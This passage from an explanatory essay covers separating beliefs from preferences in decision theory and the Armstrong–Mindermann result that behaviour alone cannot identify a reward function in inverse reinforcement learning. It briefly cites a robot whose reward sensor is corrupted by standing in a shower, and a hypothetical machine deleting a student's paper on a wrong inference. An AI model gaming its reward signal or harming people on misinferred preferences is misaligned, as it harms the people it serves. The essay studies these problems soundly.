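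Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't solve the problem. Economists often use a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error. The wife would report 90% under this rule, because she cares far more about avoiding the penalty in the state where money is worth more to her. Tsakas argues against all such schemes. Each amounts to a menu of bets, and two people with different beliefs can have identical preferences among bets. They would pick the same bet, so the scheme would record the same belief for both and be wrong about at least one.

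The same error can make people look overconfident. Suppose a supporter thinks their party has an even chance of winning an election, but would value money 50% more if it won. The supporter would report a 60% chance under the scoring rule. Tsakas warns that experiments on motivated beliefs, which people shift towards what they would like to be true, may partly measure this effect.

In a letter to the decision theorist Robert Aumann, Savage called the problem with this assumption serious but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*). One reason to live with it is that every rescaled pair of probabilities and utilities predicts the same choices among the same bets. But the choice of pair matters when someone wants to use the wife's forecast or predict her other choices, such as whether she will book a holiday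 for next summer.

The assumption also depends on which prize the researcher treats as having a constant value. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen next year, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar at the lower rate and winning a dollar at the higher one. If dollars have the same value to them at both rates, they must think the two rates equally likely. But in yen, the same prizes are 100 at the lower rate and 200 at the higher one. If yen have the same value to them at both rates, they must think the lower rate twice as likely as the higher one. The researcher can't tell from their choices among bets which currency to hold constant.

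### When ordinary choices go further

In some settings it is easier to accept that utility doesn't depend on the state. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, considers an employer who favours one group of applicants over another. Suppose the employer hires men more often than women, although half of each group would succeed in the job. The employer may underestimate women's chance of success or may simply prefer to employ men, and either could produce the gap in hiring. Records of recruits' performance show the true success rates, but not what the employer believed when hiring.

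Duraj proves that an analyst can recover both the employer's beliefs and tastes by observing how often the employer picks each option from many menus. The analyst can then check whether the beliefs are biased by comparing them with the recorded outcomes. The result holds only if the employer values a given payoff equally whether the recruit succeeds or fails. This condition fails if the employer has a hidden stake in the recruit's failure, perhaps because it would discredit a rival who recommended the recruit.

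Observing a second kind of choice can also help separate information from motives. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) considers a doctor who may leave an experimental treatment off the list of options for fear of being blamed later for not choosing it. A well-informed doctor who greatly fears blame can have the same preferences among lists as a less informed doctor who fears it less. But in the model, this fear doesn't affect which treatment the doctor picks once the list is fixed, so those picks reveal the doctor's information. Given that information, the preferences among lists reveal how strong the fear is.

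### Breaking the tie with a sure outcome

The three explanations of the pill-taker's behaviour predict different answers to one further question. Offer the person a choice between certain recovery and certain continued illness. The difference in the chance of recovery is now 1, so the log-odds of choosing recovery equal $v$:

| | Strong belief, mild wish to recover | Weak belief, strong wish to recover | Thinks the pill harms, wants to stay ill |
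|---|---|---|---|
| Believed gain from the pill | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Value of recovery | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Takes the pill | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses certain recovery | 62% | 88% | 38% |

The learner can read $v$ from the last row and divide 0.4 by it to get the believed gain from the pill.

This works because the learner assumes it already knows one of the person's beliefs, that the cure is certain to work. Suppose someone values recovery at 2 but believes the "certain" cure has only an even chance of working. They will choose it with log-odds of 1, so the learner will estimate the value of recovery at 1 and the believed gain from the pill at 0.4, twice the true figure. The method also assumes that the person is equally noisy in both choices and values recovery equally whether it comes from the pill or the cure.

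The learner also assumes that the person values the pill only as a way to recover. Someone who values recovery at 2, knows the pill is useless and values the routine of taking it at 0.4 would choose certain recovery 88% of the time. The learner would infer that they believed the pill helped. It could correct this by observing how often they take a pill they are sure does nothing. That is hard to arrange, since people who know a pill is a placebo may still expect it to help.

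To complete Savage's theory, decision theorists have proposed similar comparisons. *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey by Drèze and Rustichini, concludes that observable choices cannot identify the probabilities of events the person cannot influence, and suggests using hypothetical preferences. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) ask people to rank combinations of a prize and a state. In their example, a football fan compares watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines.

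These comparisons put the utilities of different states on a common scale. A consistency axiom links them to the fan's actual choices under uncertainty. If two plans differ only in what happens when it rains, the fan must rank them the same way in these comparisons as in actual choices. Karni and Schmeidler prove that the fan's probabilities are then unique, provided that in every state the fan prefers some prizes to others. They admit that it is "hard to imagine an actual situation involving this kind of choice", because nobody can choose the weather along with the seat.

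A related method is to ask people what they would choose if the states had stated probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive probabilities and utilities together by requiring a person's actual preferences to be consistent with these hypothetical ones. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the researcher must pick the hypothetical probabilities arbitrarily, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The paper finds that a system developed from an earlier one by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee a unique answer. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) instead let people compare lotteries held in different states.

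All these methods rely on what people say they would choose in situations they will never face. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. On that view, a learner would need to ask people questions as well as watch them.

### When people can influence the outcome

Drèze looked for a way to separate probabilities from utilities using real choices. People can often affect which state occurs, for example by dieting or driving carefully, which economists call moral hazard. Drèze first used moral hazard to make this separation in a 1958 dissertation, and published the full model in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987).

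In a simple version with the pill, someone thinks they have a 30% chance of waking up well without it and a 50% chance with it, and a dollar is worth twice as much to them when they are well. Without being given any of this information, the learner offers them small payments that depend on how they wake up, and records how often they take the pill. Offering $10 in either case makes the pill more attractive, because the pill raises the chance of getting the money when it is worth more. Offering $10 if they wake up well and $20 if they wake up ill doesn't change how often they take it. The two payments must therefore be worth the same to them, so a dollar when well is worth two when ill.

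The learner can now use an ordinary bet to infer the person's belief. On an evening without the pill, the person is indifferent between winning $7 if they wake up well and winning $6 if they wake up ill. A learner that treated all dollars alike would infer that the person believes they have a 46% chance of waking up well. Doubling the value of the $7 gives odds of 6 to 14, or a 30% chance, which is what the person actually believes.

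The pill and the payments together separate belief from desire, which the pill alone did not do. The method fails if the person thinks the pill has no effect, because then no payment changes how often they take it. In each state, a dollar must also be worth the same to them whether or not they took the pill. Drèze states the corresponding assumption explicitly and notes that without it, other combinations of probabilities and utilities may fit.

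With more states, the person needs more ways to change the probabilities. Drèze imagines a sailor planning an ocean crossing who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a crew makes a broken mast less likely in a storm, but doesn't affect whether a storm comes. The next day's forecast changes the sailor's probability of a storm. Together, the crew and the forecast are enough to separate the sailor's probabilities from the sailor's utilities, but neither is enough alone. In general, the available actions and information must produce at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

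The scope of this approach is still disputed. In a paper on moral hazard and Savage's framework, Baccelli argues that influence over events is not enough in general to identify beliefs. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) also argues against the view that such influence is necessary, saying the problem can be solved without it.

### Asking about something else

Tsakas avoids impossible choices and the need for influence by asking about a second event, called a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man is entered in a trial without knowing it, and has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which treatment he received. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one it was. A scoring rule can therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely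 if he doesn't.

Suppose she answers that the chance he got the drug is 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50%, because she knows how the trial works. If $p$ is her probability that he will recover, then $0.8p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.5$, so $p$ is 25%. This includes any benefit she expects from the drug. We can also find her probability that he would recover on the placebo. If he recovers, she thinks there is a 20% chance that he got the placebo, so her probability that he both got the placebo and recovered is 20% of 25%, or 5%. Dividing this by the 50% chance that he got the placebo gives 10%, the belief that we couldn't infer from the insurance price.

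A researcher can tell from her choices whether the 80% and the 40% differ, as the method requires, but not whether she accepts the trial's stated odds, thinks the placebo leaves his chances unchanged, or is indifferent to the treatment once she knows the outcome. If the drug had lasting side effects, money might be worth less to her if he had taken the drug, and her choices would again mix her beliefs with her desires. Tsakas compares choosing a proxy to choosing an instrumental variable in econometrics, where researchers also look for a variable whose untestable assumptions they can defend. If the trial is unsuitable, a researcher could use a gene linked to recovery that half of all men carry, or a prognosis from a doctor who has a 50% chance of being a charlatan.

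## Why any reward function fits any behaviour

In the trade-offs between beliefs and desires, the person always chose by the softmax rule. But people procrastinate, forget things and plan only a few steps ahead, so a learner may not know what rule they follow. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the learner assumes nothing about the rule, it can learn nothing about the reward function from behaviour.

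### The theorem and its proof

They assume the learner already knows the true dynamics and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore can't help, and only the decomposition is unknown. The policy is deterministic, with one action for each state.

Let $R$ be a reward function with values between $-1$ and 1, and let $p$ be a planner. The pair $(p, R)$ is a decomposition of the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Theorem 1 has two parts:

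- For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.
- For every planner $p$ that can produce $\pi$ at all, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

The first part is true because one possible planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function, including $R$. The second part is true by definition, because a planner "can produce $\pi$" only if some reward function makes it return $\pi$.

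Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It works because a planner specifies what the person would do under every possible reward function, while the person has only one. The learner therefore observes only one of the planner's outputs, and the person's behaviour doesn't constrain the other outputs.

Working with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, the learner has to average over planners:

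$$P(\pi|R) = \sum_p P(\pi|R,p)\,P(p)$$

The learner needs $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before it has seen any behaviour. Suppose it has a finite list of reward functions and treats all planners as equally likely. With two states and two actions there are four possible policies, and for each reward function exactly a quarter of the planners produce the observed policy. Every reward function therefore explains the behaviour equally well, so seeing the behaviour doesn't change the probability the learner gives to each one.

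### Five explanations of one policy

Suppose someone takes a pill when they are ill and skips it when they are well. A plausible decomposition is that they value each day of being well at 1, dislike taking the pill by 0.05, and believe it raises their chance of waking up well from 30% to 50%. Suppose they also expect a 90% chance of staying well from one day to the next, with or without the pill, and have a discount factor of 0.9. Being well is then worth about 1.64 more to them than being ill. Taking the pill when ill has an expected benefit of $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 1.64$, or about 0.3, which outweighs their dislike of it, while taking it when well has no benefit.

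Armstrong and Mindermann construct three much stranger decompositions, which they call degenerate:

- The indifferent planner, $p_\pi$, returns $\pi$ for every reward function. They pair it with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner, $p_g$, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
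- The anti-greedy planner, $-p_g$, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. They pair it with $-R_\pi$.

The last of these is an example of a sign flip that works on any decomposition. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$. Negating both parts of the plausible explanation of the pill-taker describes a person who wants to be ill, slightly enjoys the pill, and plans carefully to get as little as possible of what they want.

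| Decomposition | Take when ill | Skip when ill | Take when well | Skip when well | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | Looks ahead for the highest total |
| Plausible, flipped | 0.05 | 0 | −0.95 | −1 | Looks ahead for the lowest total |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and returns the policy |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward in each state |
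| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest reward in each state |

In every row, the person takes the pill when ill and skips it when well. But a helper who accepted the plausible row would look for a medicine that works, while one who accepted the flipped row would try to keep the person ill. Under the indifferent row, nothing the helper did would matter, and under the greedy row, the person already behaves perfectly. Under the anti-greedy row, the person gets 1 less than the best possible reward at every step, so a helper would try to reverse every choice they make.

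### Half of the worst case

A machine that has to act without knowing which decomposition is right might look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how little this can achieve, using a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The result concerns regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy available.

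Everitt and colleagues study a robot that observes its rewards through an unreliable channel. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's sensor and produce the highest possible reading. If the robot knows nothing about how the channel can fail, it cannot tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

Their proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror image of a reward of $x$ is $1 - x$. Over $t$ steps, a policy that earns $G$ under the original rewards earns $t - G$ under the mirrored ones. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under the original rewards. The policy's regret is then $M - G$ under the original rewards and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ under the mirrored ones. These add up to

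$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m$$

so at least one of them is half of $M - m$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the regret of the worst possible policy, choosing the rewards for which it is largest gives the bound. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that it can't rule out makes its regret at least half as large as the worst that any policy could suffer.

Suppose a machine controls whether a person is well or ill on each of the next ten days, but has no information about which the person prefers. If it keeps the person well throughout, either all ten days are right or all ten are wrong. If it divides the days equally, five are wrong whichever state the person prefers, and no plan guarantees fewer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this bound to regret measured as a share of the attainable reward, and gives a similar example in which the best policy alternates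 between two states and loses half of that reward.

A machine that hedges as well as possible can therefore still lose half. One that commits to a single inferred reward function can lose everything, because a policy that maximises $R$ also minimises $-R$. Doing nothing doesn't avoid this, since it is also a policy. But the bound assumes the machine knows nothing about what the person wants, and it doesn't predict how much a machine would actually lose. If the machine can rule out that the person wants to be ill, it can keep them well for all ten days with no regret.

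An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought this part added little to the earlier result. The reviewer argued that the planner plays the same role as the unreliable channel, so in both cases a learner that makes no assumptions about it can't work out the rewards. The proofs support this reading. Everitt and colleagues reverse both the rewards and the channel, which leaves the observations unchanged, and the sign flip reverses the reward function and the planner with the same effect.

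Both papers compare their results with Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore succeed only by assuming something about the problem. Researchers usually get around such results by assuming that simpler explanations are more likely, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption is not enough here.

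### Why more environments do not help

When a person always chooses optimally, new environments reveal more about the reward function because the learner knows how the person turns rewards into actions. In the experiments Amin and Singh proposed, a person who chooses to live in one state rather than another must value it at least as much. If the learner also allows for someone who minimises reward, the same choice could mean the state is worse. The experiments would still produce a complete ranking of the states, but the learner couldn't tell which end was best.

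Theorem 1 already covers any number of environments, because a learner can combine them into one by adding a label such as "door working" or "door broken" to each state. The person's behaviour in all of them is then a single policy, and the indifferent planner reproduces it under any reward function.

This planner is just a list of everything the person does, so it seems reasonable to demand a less arbitrary one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and they favour simple planners. They point out that this assumption doesn't rule out the sign flip, because someone who maximises $R$ in every environment behaves exactly like someone who minimises $-R$ in every environment.

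In a blog post, Armstrong gives an example with three possible explanations, none of them perverse. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it keeps pressing another button. Pressing the switch again returns it to the first. The agent may want the first button pressed, with the switch overriding its wishes as coercive brain surgery might. Or it may want the second button pressed, with the switch freeing it from some constraint, as a person might be freed from annoying social obligations. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. Watching the agent with the switch in both positions is like watching it in two environments, and all three explanations fit both. Whether a helper should press the switch depends on which explanation is right.

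Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing the planner, to the two that Amin and Singh had identified. Unlike a difference of scale, this ambiguity matters a great deal to a helper. New environments may not resolve it, although breaking the door did resolve the ambiguity about the shaped reward.

### Mistaken beliefs are one kind of planner

A person who chooses sensibly but has false beliefs about the dynamics can be modelled by a planner that uses those beliefs. For any believed dynamics $B$, let $p_B$ be the planner that applies the softmax rule to action values calculated with $B$. Each $B$ gives a different planner, and for each planner some reward function reproduces the policy. This is a softmax version of the second part of Theorem 1, with an explicit formula for the reward function.

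The first part does not carry over. A softmax chooser who values everything equally will choose at random regardless of their beliefs, so a reward of zero can't explain someone who takes a pill 60% of the time. If the learner knows that false beliefs are the person's only failing, it can rule out some reward functions, but every set of beliefs still fits the behaviour. If the learner must also allow for the indifferent planner, it can no longer rule out those reward functions.

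Knowing that the planner has this form also makes other evidence more useful. Rawat and Rust describe research from 2025 that identified what professional tennis players believe about how their serving strategy affects their chance of winning. Such inferences are easier when researchers can treat the reward function as known. If the planner were unrestricted, researchers could learn nothing about the players' beliefs even from a known reward function, because an indifferent planner paired with that function would also fit the players' behaviour.

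Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But an observer who saw only the dates might suppose that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Both explanations involve a false belief. A third explanation is that the student had no false belief but gave too much weight to the near future when planning, and so must have enjoyed the long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues warn that a machine that accepted this third explanation might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

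### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. In their version, the person's behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be.

The two arguments have similar logic, since both conclusions need a premise that the facts do not supply, but their subjects are less alike. "This person wants to recover" describes someone, and it can be true even if they ought to want something else. We make an "ought" judgement when we decide which of their actions count as mistakes, or what a machine should do for them. What Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions are premises about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Which reward functions are likely could be a factual matter about people, even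 if their behaviour alone can't settle it.

Philosophers also disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took the passage to mean that no purely factual premises can validly imply a conclusion about what ought to be. Some think Hume ruled out only strict demonstration and left room for arguments from probability. If they are right, Theorem 1 goes further than Hume did, because without some view of which planners are likely, behaviour doesn't even make one reward function more probable than another.

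On another reading, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to discover virtue and vice, but can then draw moral conclusions from facts. Armstrong gives a similar explanation of how people manage to understand one another.

### What the theorem leaves intact

People infer each other's wishes all the time. The person observed often agrees with the inference, and the observer can use it to predict what that person will do next. Armstrong accepts this in his follow-up post *Is my result wrong* and attributes it to a capacity for empathy that evolution has made similar in most people. We start with much the same assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make, so we tend to reach the same conclusions. He adds that these assumptions vary somewhat between cultures and may fail for unusual minds or in unusual situations.

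Programmers can supply such assumptions without noticing. Someone building a clickbait detector collects examples and adjusts the program until its results look right. Clickbait is something people click on but don't really want to read. Clicks alone don't show what people really want to read, so the detector relies on the programmer's judgement of that.

The theorem does not make behaviour harder to predict, because all five explanations of the pill-taker predict every action correctly. A learner that only has to forecast or copy the person can use any of them. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He says that finding a reasonable account of what the person wants would still be an open problem. He argues that even a perfectly accurate model of behaviour would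 only let a machine imitate the person, including the person's mistakes.

One response is to train the learner on examples for which the true reward function is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use such examples to train a program to infer reward functions directly from behaviour. The program doesn't need a model of the planner, but someone must know the true rewards in the examples, and the people it later observes must behave in the same way as the people in those examples.

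Readers of Armstrong's blog post thought that common sense would largely identify the right reward function. One of them had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed enough to reject the idea that they wanted the opposite of what they chose. The sandwich doesn't strictly rule that out, because someone bent on frustrating their own wishes would have made it too. The assumption that people rarely plan that way does rule it out. Armstrong agreed that such assumptions can eliminate any particular reward function, and wanted to make IRL work rather than abandon it. But Armstrong replied that a vast number of other reward functions would remain, and that nobody had yet stated the "obvious" assumptions in enough detail to find the right one.

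## Whether simplicity can pick out the right decomposition

A learner could try to choose among decompositions by using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data. "They want to get well, so they take the pill" sounds simpler than "they want to be ill and plan carefully to avoid it", but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a formal measure of simplicity doesn't support this impression. They prove that such strange explanations of a person's behaviour are among the shortest, and they conjecture that the plausible one is longer. Armstrong has only partly answered objections to this conjecture.

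### Measuring simplicity in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a description of $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the results. The complexity of a decomposition, $K(p,R)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$.

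A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each candidate a weight of $2^{-K}$ before the learner sees any evidence, so every extra bit halves the weight. Tossing a coin for each bit would produce a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries. Ray Solomonoff's version of the prior, described in *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026), adds up the probabilities of all the programs that produce the same output.

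An object's complexity depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another using a translator, so an object's complexities in the two languages differ by no more than the length of a translator. That length is the same for every object, but it can be large.

No program can calculate $K$ in general. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. The simplicity prior therefore describes an ideal learner, and nobody can settle a dispute about complexity just by computing it.

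### Why the strange explanations are short

Suppose a program describes some decomposition $(p,R)$ of a person's policy $\pi$. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into the indifferent or the greedy decomposition. The greedy planner, for example, just finds the largest number in a list, which takes a short loop in most languages. It is just as easy to reverse the signs of both parts of a decomposition, which turns the greedy decomposition into the anti-greedy one and any other into its negative.

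Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than $c$ bits to the complexity of any decomposition. In such a language,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c$$

for every decomposition $(p,R)$ that fits the policy, including the shortest one. The indifferent decomposition is therefore within $c$ bits of the minimum. The same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions, and together these results make up Proposition 7.

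By Proposition 8, the complexities of $(p,R)$ and its sign flip $(-p,-R)$ differ by at most $c$ bits. Negating both parts of a decomposition adds at most $c$ bits, and negating them again restores the original, so the bound holds in both directions.

Both proofs are valid, but they follow almost directly from the definition of a $c$-reasonable language, which already assumes that the conversions require only short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann defend that assumption with examples such as the short loop, but admit that it fails in some languages. For instance, a language could use the single symbol 0 for the plausible decomposition and require a very long program for every other one. Researchers have no agreed test for which languages are reasonable. But designing that language would require already knowing the plausible decomposition, so the language wouldn't help a learner that is still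 looking for it.

### Whether the plausible explanation is longer

These two results don't rule out that a reasonable decomposition is also the simplest. In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that any decomposition people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They don't try to prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they think such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

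They argue first that people's mistakes are complicated. In a 2004 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Most people would call this effect, known as anchoring, a mistake. A full decomposition has to specify the size of the effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

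But the policy is complicated too, and every decomposition has to reproduce it. So Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the plausible decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate one of Savage's axioms. Their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the right decomposition depends on who is judging and what they have recently heard, a program that produces it has to include those details. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without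 finding a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, the chain rule, helps to show what is at stake. Let $b$ be the person's bias function, which gives the reward they lose in each state by not acting optimally. If we take the true dynamics as given, the plausible decomposition determines both $\pi$ and $b$. Apart from small terms,

$$K(p,R) \ge K(\pi, b) \approx K(\pi) + K(b|\pi)$$

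where $K(b|\pi)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $b$ from $\pi$. The indifferent decomposition has a complexity of only about $K(\pi)$, since its bias function is zero everywhere. Conjecture 9 therefore holds if no short program could compute a person's biases from a complete record of their behaviour.

Armstrong compares the two decompositions to compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank page, while the other unpacks into the same picture and a second, detailed picture. The second file has to be larger unless the detailed picture is easy to work out from the first picture.

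The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this exception may apply. His Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is that the plausible decomposition is the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Suppose someone decides whether to take a pill in 1,000 combinations of symptoms and prices. A table of their choices takes 1,000 bits, but a program that weighs the expected benefit against the price might reproduce the table in 200. An indifferent planner can generate the policy with the same program, but it needs extra instructions to ignore the reward function. If those take 10 bits, the indifferent decomposition takes 210 bits, compared with 200 for the plausible one.

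If the hypothesis is true, the complexity of human biases doesn't matter, because every decomposition has to reproduce their effects. A program can also contain information that its output lacks and still be shorter than the output. For example, the phrase "a thousand nines" contains the spelling of "nines", which the number itself does not, yet the phrase is much shorter than the number.

Armstrong replies that if a simple way to compute biases from behaviour existed, someone would probably have found it. The failure to find one is weak evidence, because short programs can be very hard to find and nobody has had a complete human policy to work from. Armstrong also makes a stronger point, that anchoring is a bias but paying more for better-tasting chocolate isn't, so the plausible decomposition has to treat them differently. Suppose the pill-taker treats a price of $4.99 as if it were $4.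 Any program for their behaviour has to include this quirk, but it could appear in the planner as a mistake or in the reward function as a fondness for prices ending in 99, and the two programs could be almost the same length.

Simplicity helps in some cases. Kokotajlo imagines someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. One explanation is that they want to help the poor but have a different excuse for each of these behaviors. Another is that they want to appear to care. Most of us would accept the second explanation because it is much simpler.

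Even so, Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity won't be enough in general. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may have many parts, none of which is clearly a planner or a reward function. People would then have to decide which parts a helper should respect and which it should try to improve on.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also objects that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. A physical theory combines laws $L$ with initial conditions $C$ to produce the history of the universe $E$, so that $L(C) = E$. Physical theories have degenerate versions too, such as one where the universe begins as an empty void and the law is "$E$ happens", or one where $E$ is itself the initial condition and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest theory, because they can use that theory to generate $E$.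 The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them. Yet most people still think simplicity is a good guide to physical laws.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter noted that predicting events doesn't require separating laws from initial conditions. Similarly, a learner can predict behaviour with any decomposition that fits. The separation matters for counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the only law is "$E$ happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so publishing the codes looks harmless.

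Another commenter doubted that even counterfactuals require the separation. A program that predicts sequences could take a history in which the codes appear online and predict what happens next. But this wouldn't solve the problem with preferences, because the policy already specifies what a person would do in every situation, but a helper needs to know which outcomes would be better for them.

Another reply, which seems to identify the most important difference, is that history contains a vast number of examples of what physical laws do with different inputs, because the laws turn each state of the universe into the next. The learner, by contrast, sees only one of the planner's outputs. Physicists can also choose the conditions of their experiments, but nobody can give a person a different reward function and watch the same planner work on it. Paying someone to behave differently doesn't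 change their reward function, which already includes the value they place on money.

Armstrong illustrates a related difference in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a joke theory, "angel general relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No observation could change the relative probability of the two theories, but this doesn't matter in practice because their predictions are the same. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions forever, but a machine that acted on one would do very different things from a machine that acted on the other.

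In one reader's example, a machine might conclude that someone drinks coffee only because they can't wake up without it, and help them drink less. It might also conclude that they avoid heroin by mistake, since they would keep taking it if they tried it. Each conclusion can fit everything the person does if the machine assumes they are irrational in a suitable way. Another reader noted that even the two theories of relativity could lead to different actions if someone cared about the angels.

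### What a few bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann describe two decompositions as having "comparable complexity" if they are within $c$ bits of each other, but their probabilities can still differ greatly. A gap of 10 bits, little more than one character of ordinary text, gives odds of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. If $c$ were 100 bits, one of two "comparable" decompositions could be about $10^{30}$ times as probable as the other.

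Armstrong and Mindermann therefore go too far when they conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity can't distinguish a reward function from its negative. For a machine that maximises expected reward, a single bit would be enough to choose between the two. If $R$ is twice as probable as $-R$, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}R - \tfrac{1}{3}R = \tfrac{1}{3}R$$

and any policy that is best for $\tfrac{1}{3}R$ is also best for $R$. The indifferent decomposition wouldn't affect the machine's choice at all, because its reward is zero whatever the machine does.

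Either decomposition could have the shorter program. One program might describe the pill-taker as maximising the number of days they are well, and another as minimising the number of days they are ill. Apart from a constant, the second program describes the sign-flipped decomposition, with a reward for illness and a planner that minimises reward. Neither program is obviously shorter. In a language with a built-in instruction for finding a minimum but not a maximum, the second would probably be shorter, and a machine that chose the shorter program would try to keep the person ill.

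When a learner only has to predict, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the true theory predicts every observation with certainty, while a false theory is 10 bits shorter but gives each observation a probability of one half. The false theory loses its advantage after 10 observations. But two decompositions of the same policy always make the same predictions, so observations never change the odds that the language gives them at the start.

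A commenter argued that there must be very many decompositions about as complex as the right one, so the right one is unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that choosing by simplicity is not choosing at random, and that adding a twist to a theory makes it longer. The odds depend on both the number of rivals and their extra length. If each extra bit halves a decomposition's weight, a single rival that is 10 bits longer has about 0.1% as much weight as the plausible decomposition, but 1,000 such rivals together have about 98% as much.

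Armstrong says that a programmer could rule out the three degenerate decompositions with two bits of extra information, but others almost as degenerate would replace them. Excluding those would take more information, and by the end the programmer would have specified the right answer by hand. Kokotajlo replies that this extra information is unnecessary if the plausible decomposition is the shortest. Resolving the sign flip would take only one bit, but someone would have to know which sign is right.

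Another commenter suggested using what people say about themselves, for example that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. Armstrong answered that speaking is also behaviour. To treat such a statement as evidence about preferences, a learner must assume something about when people tell the truth.

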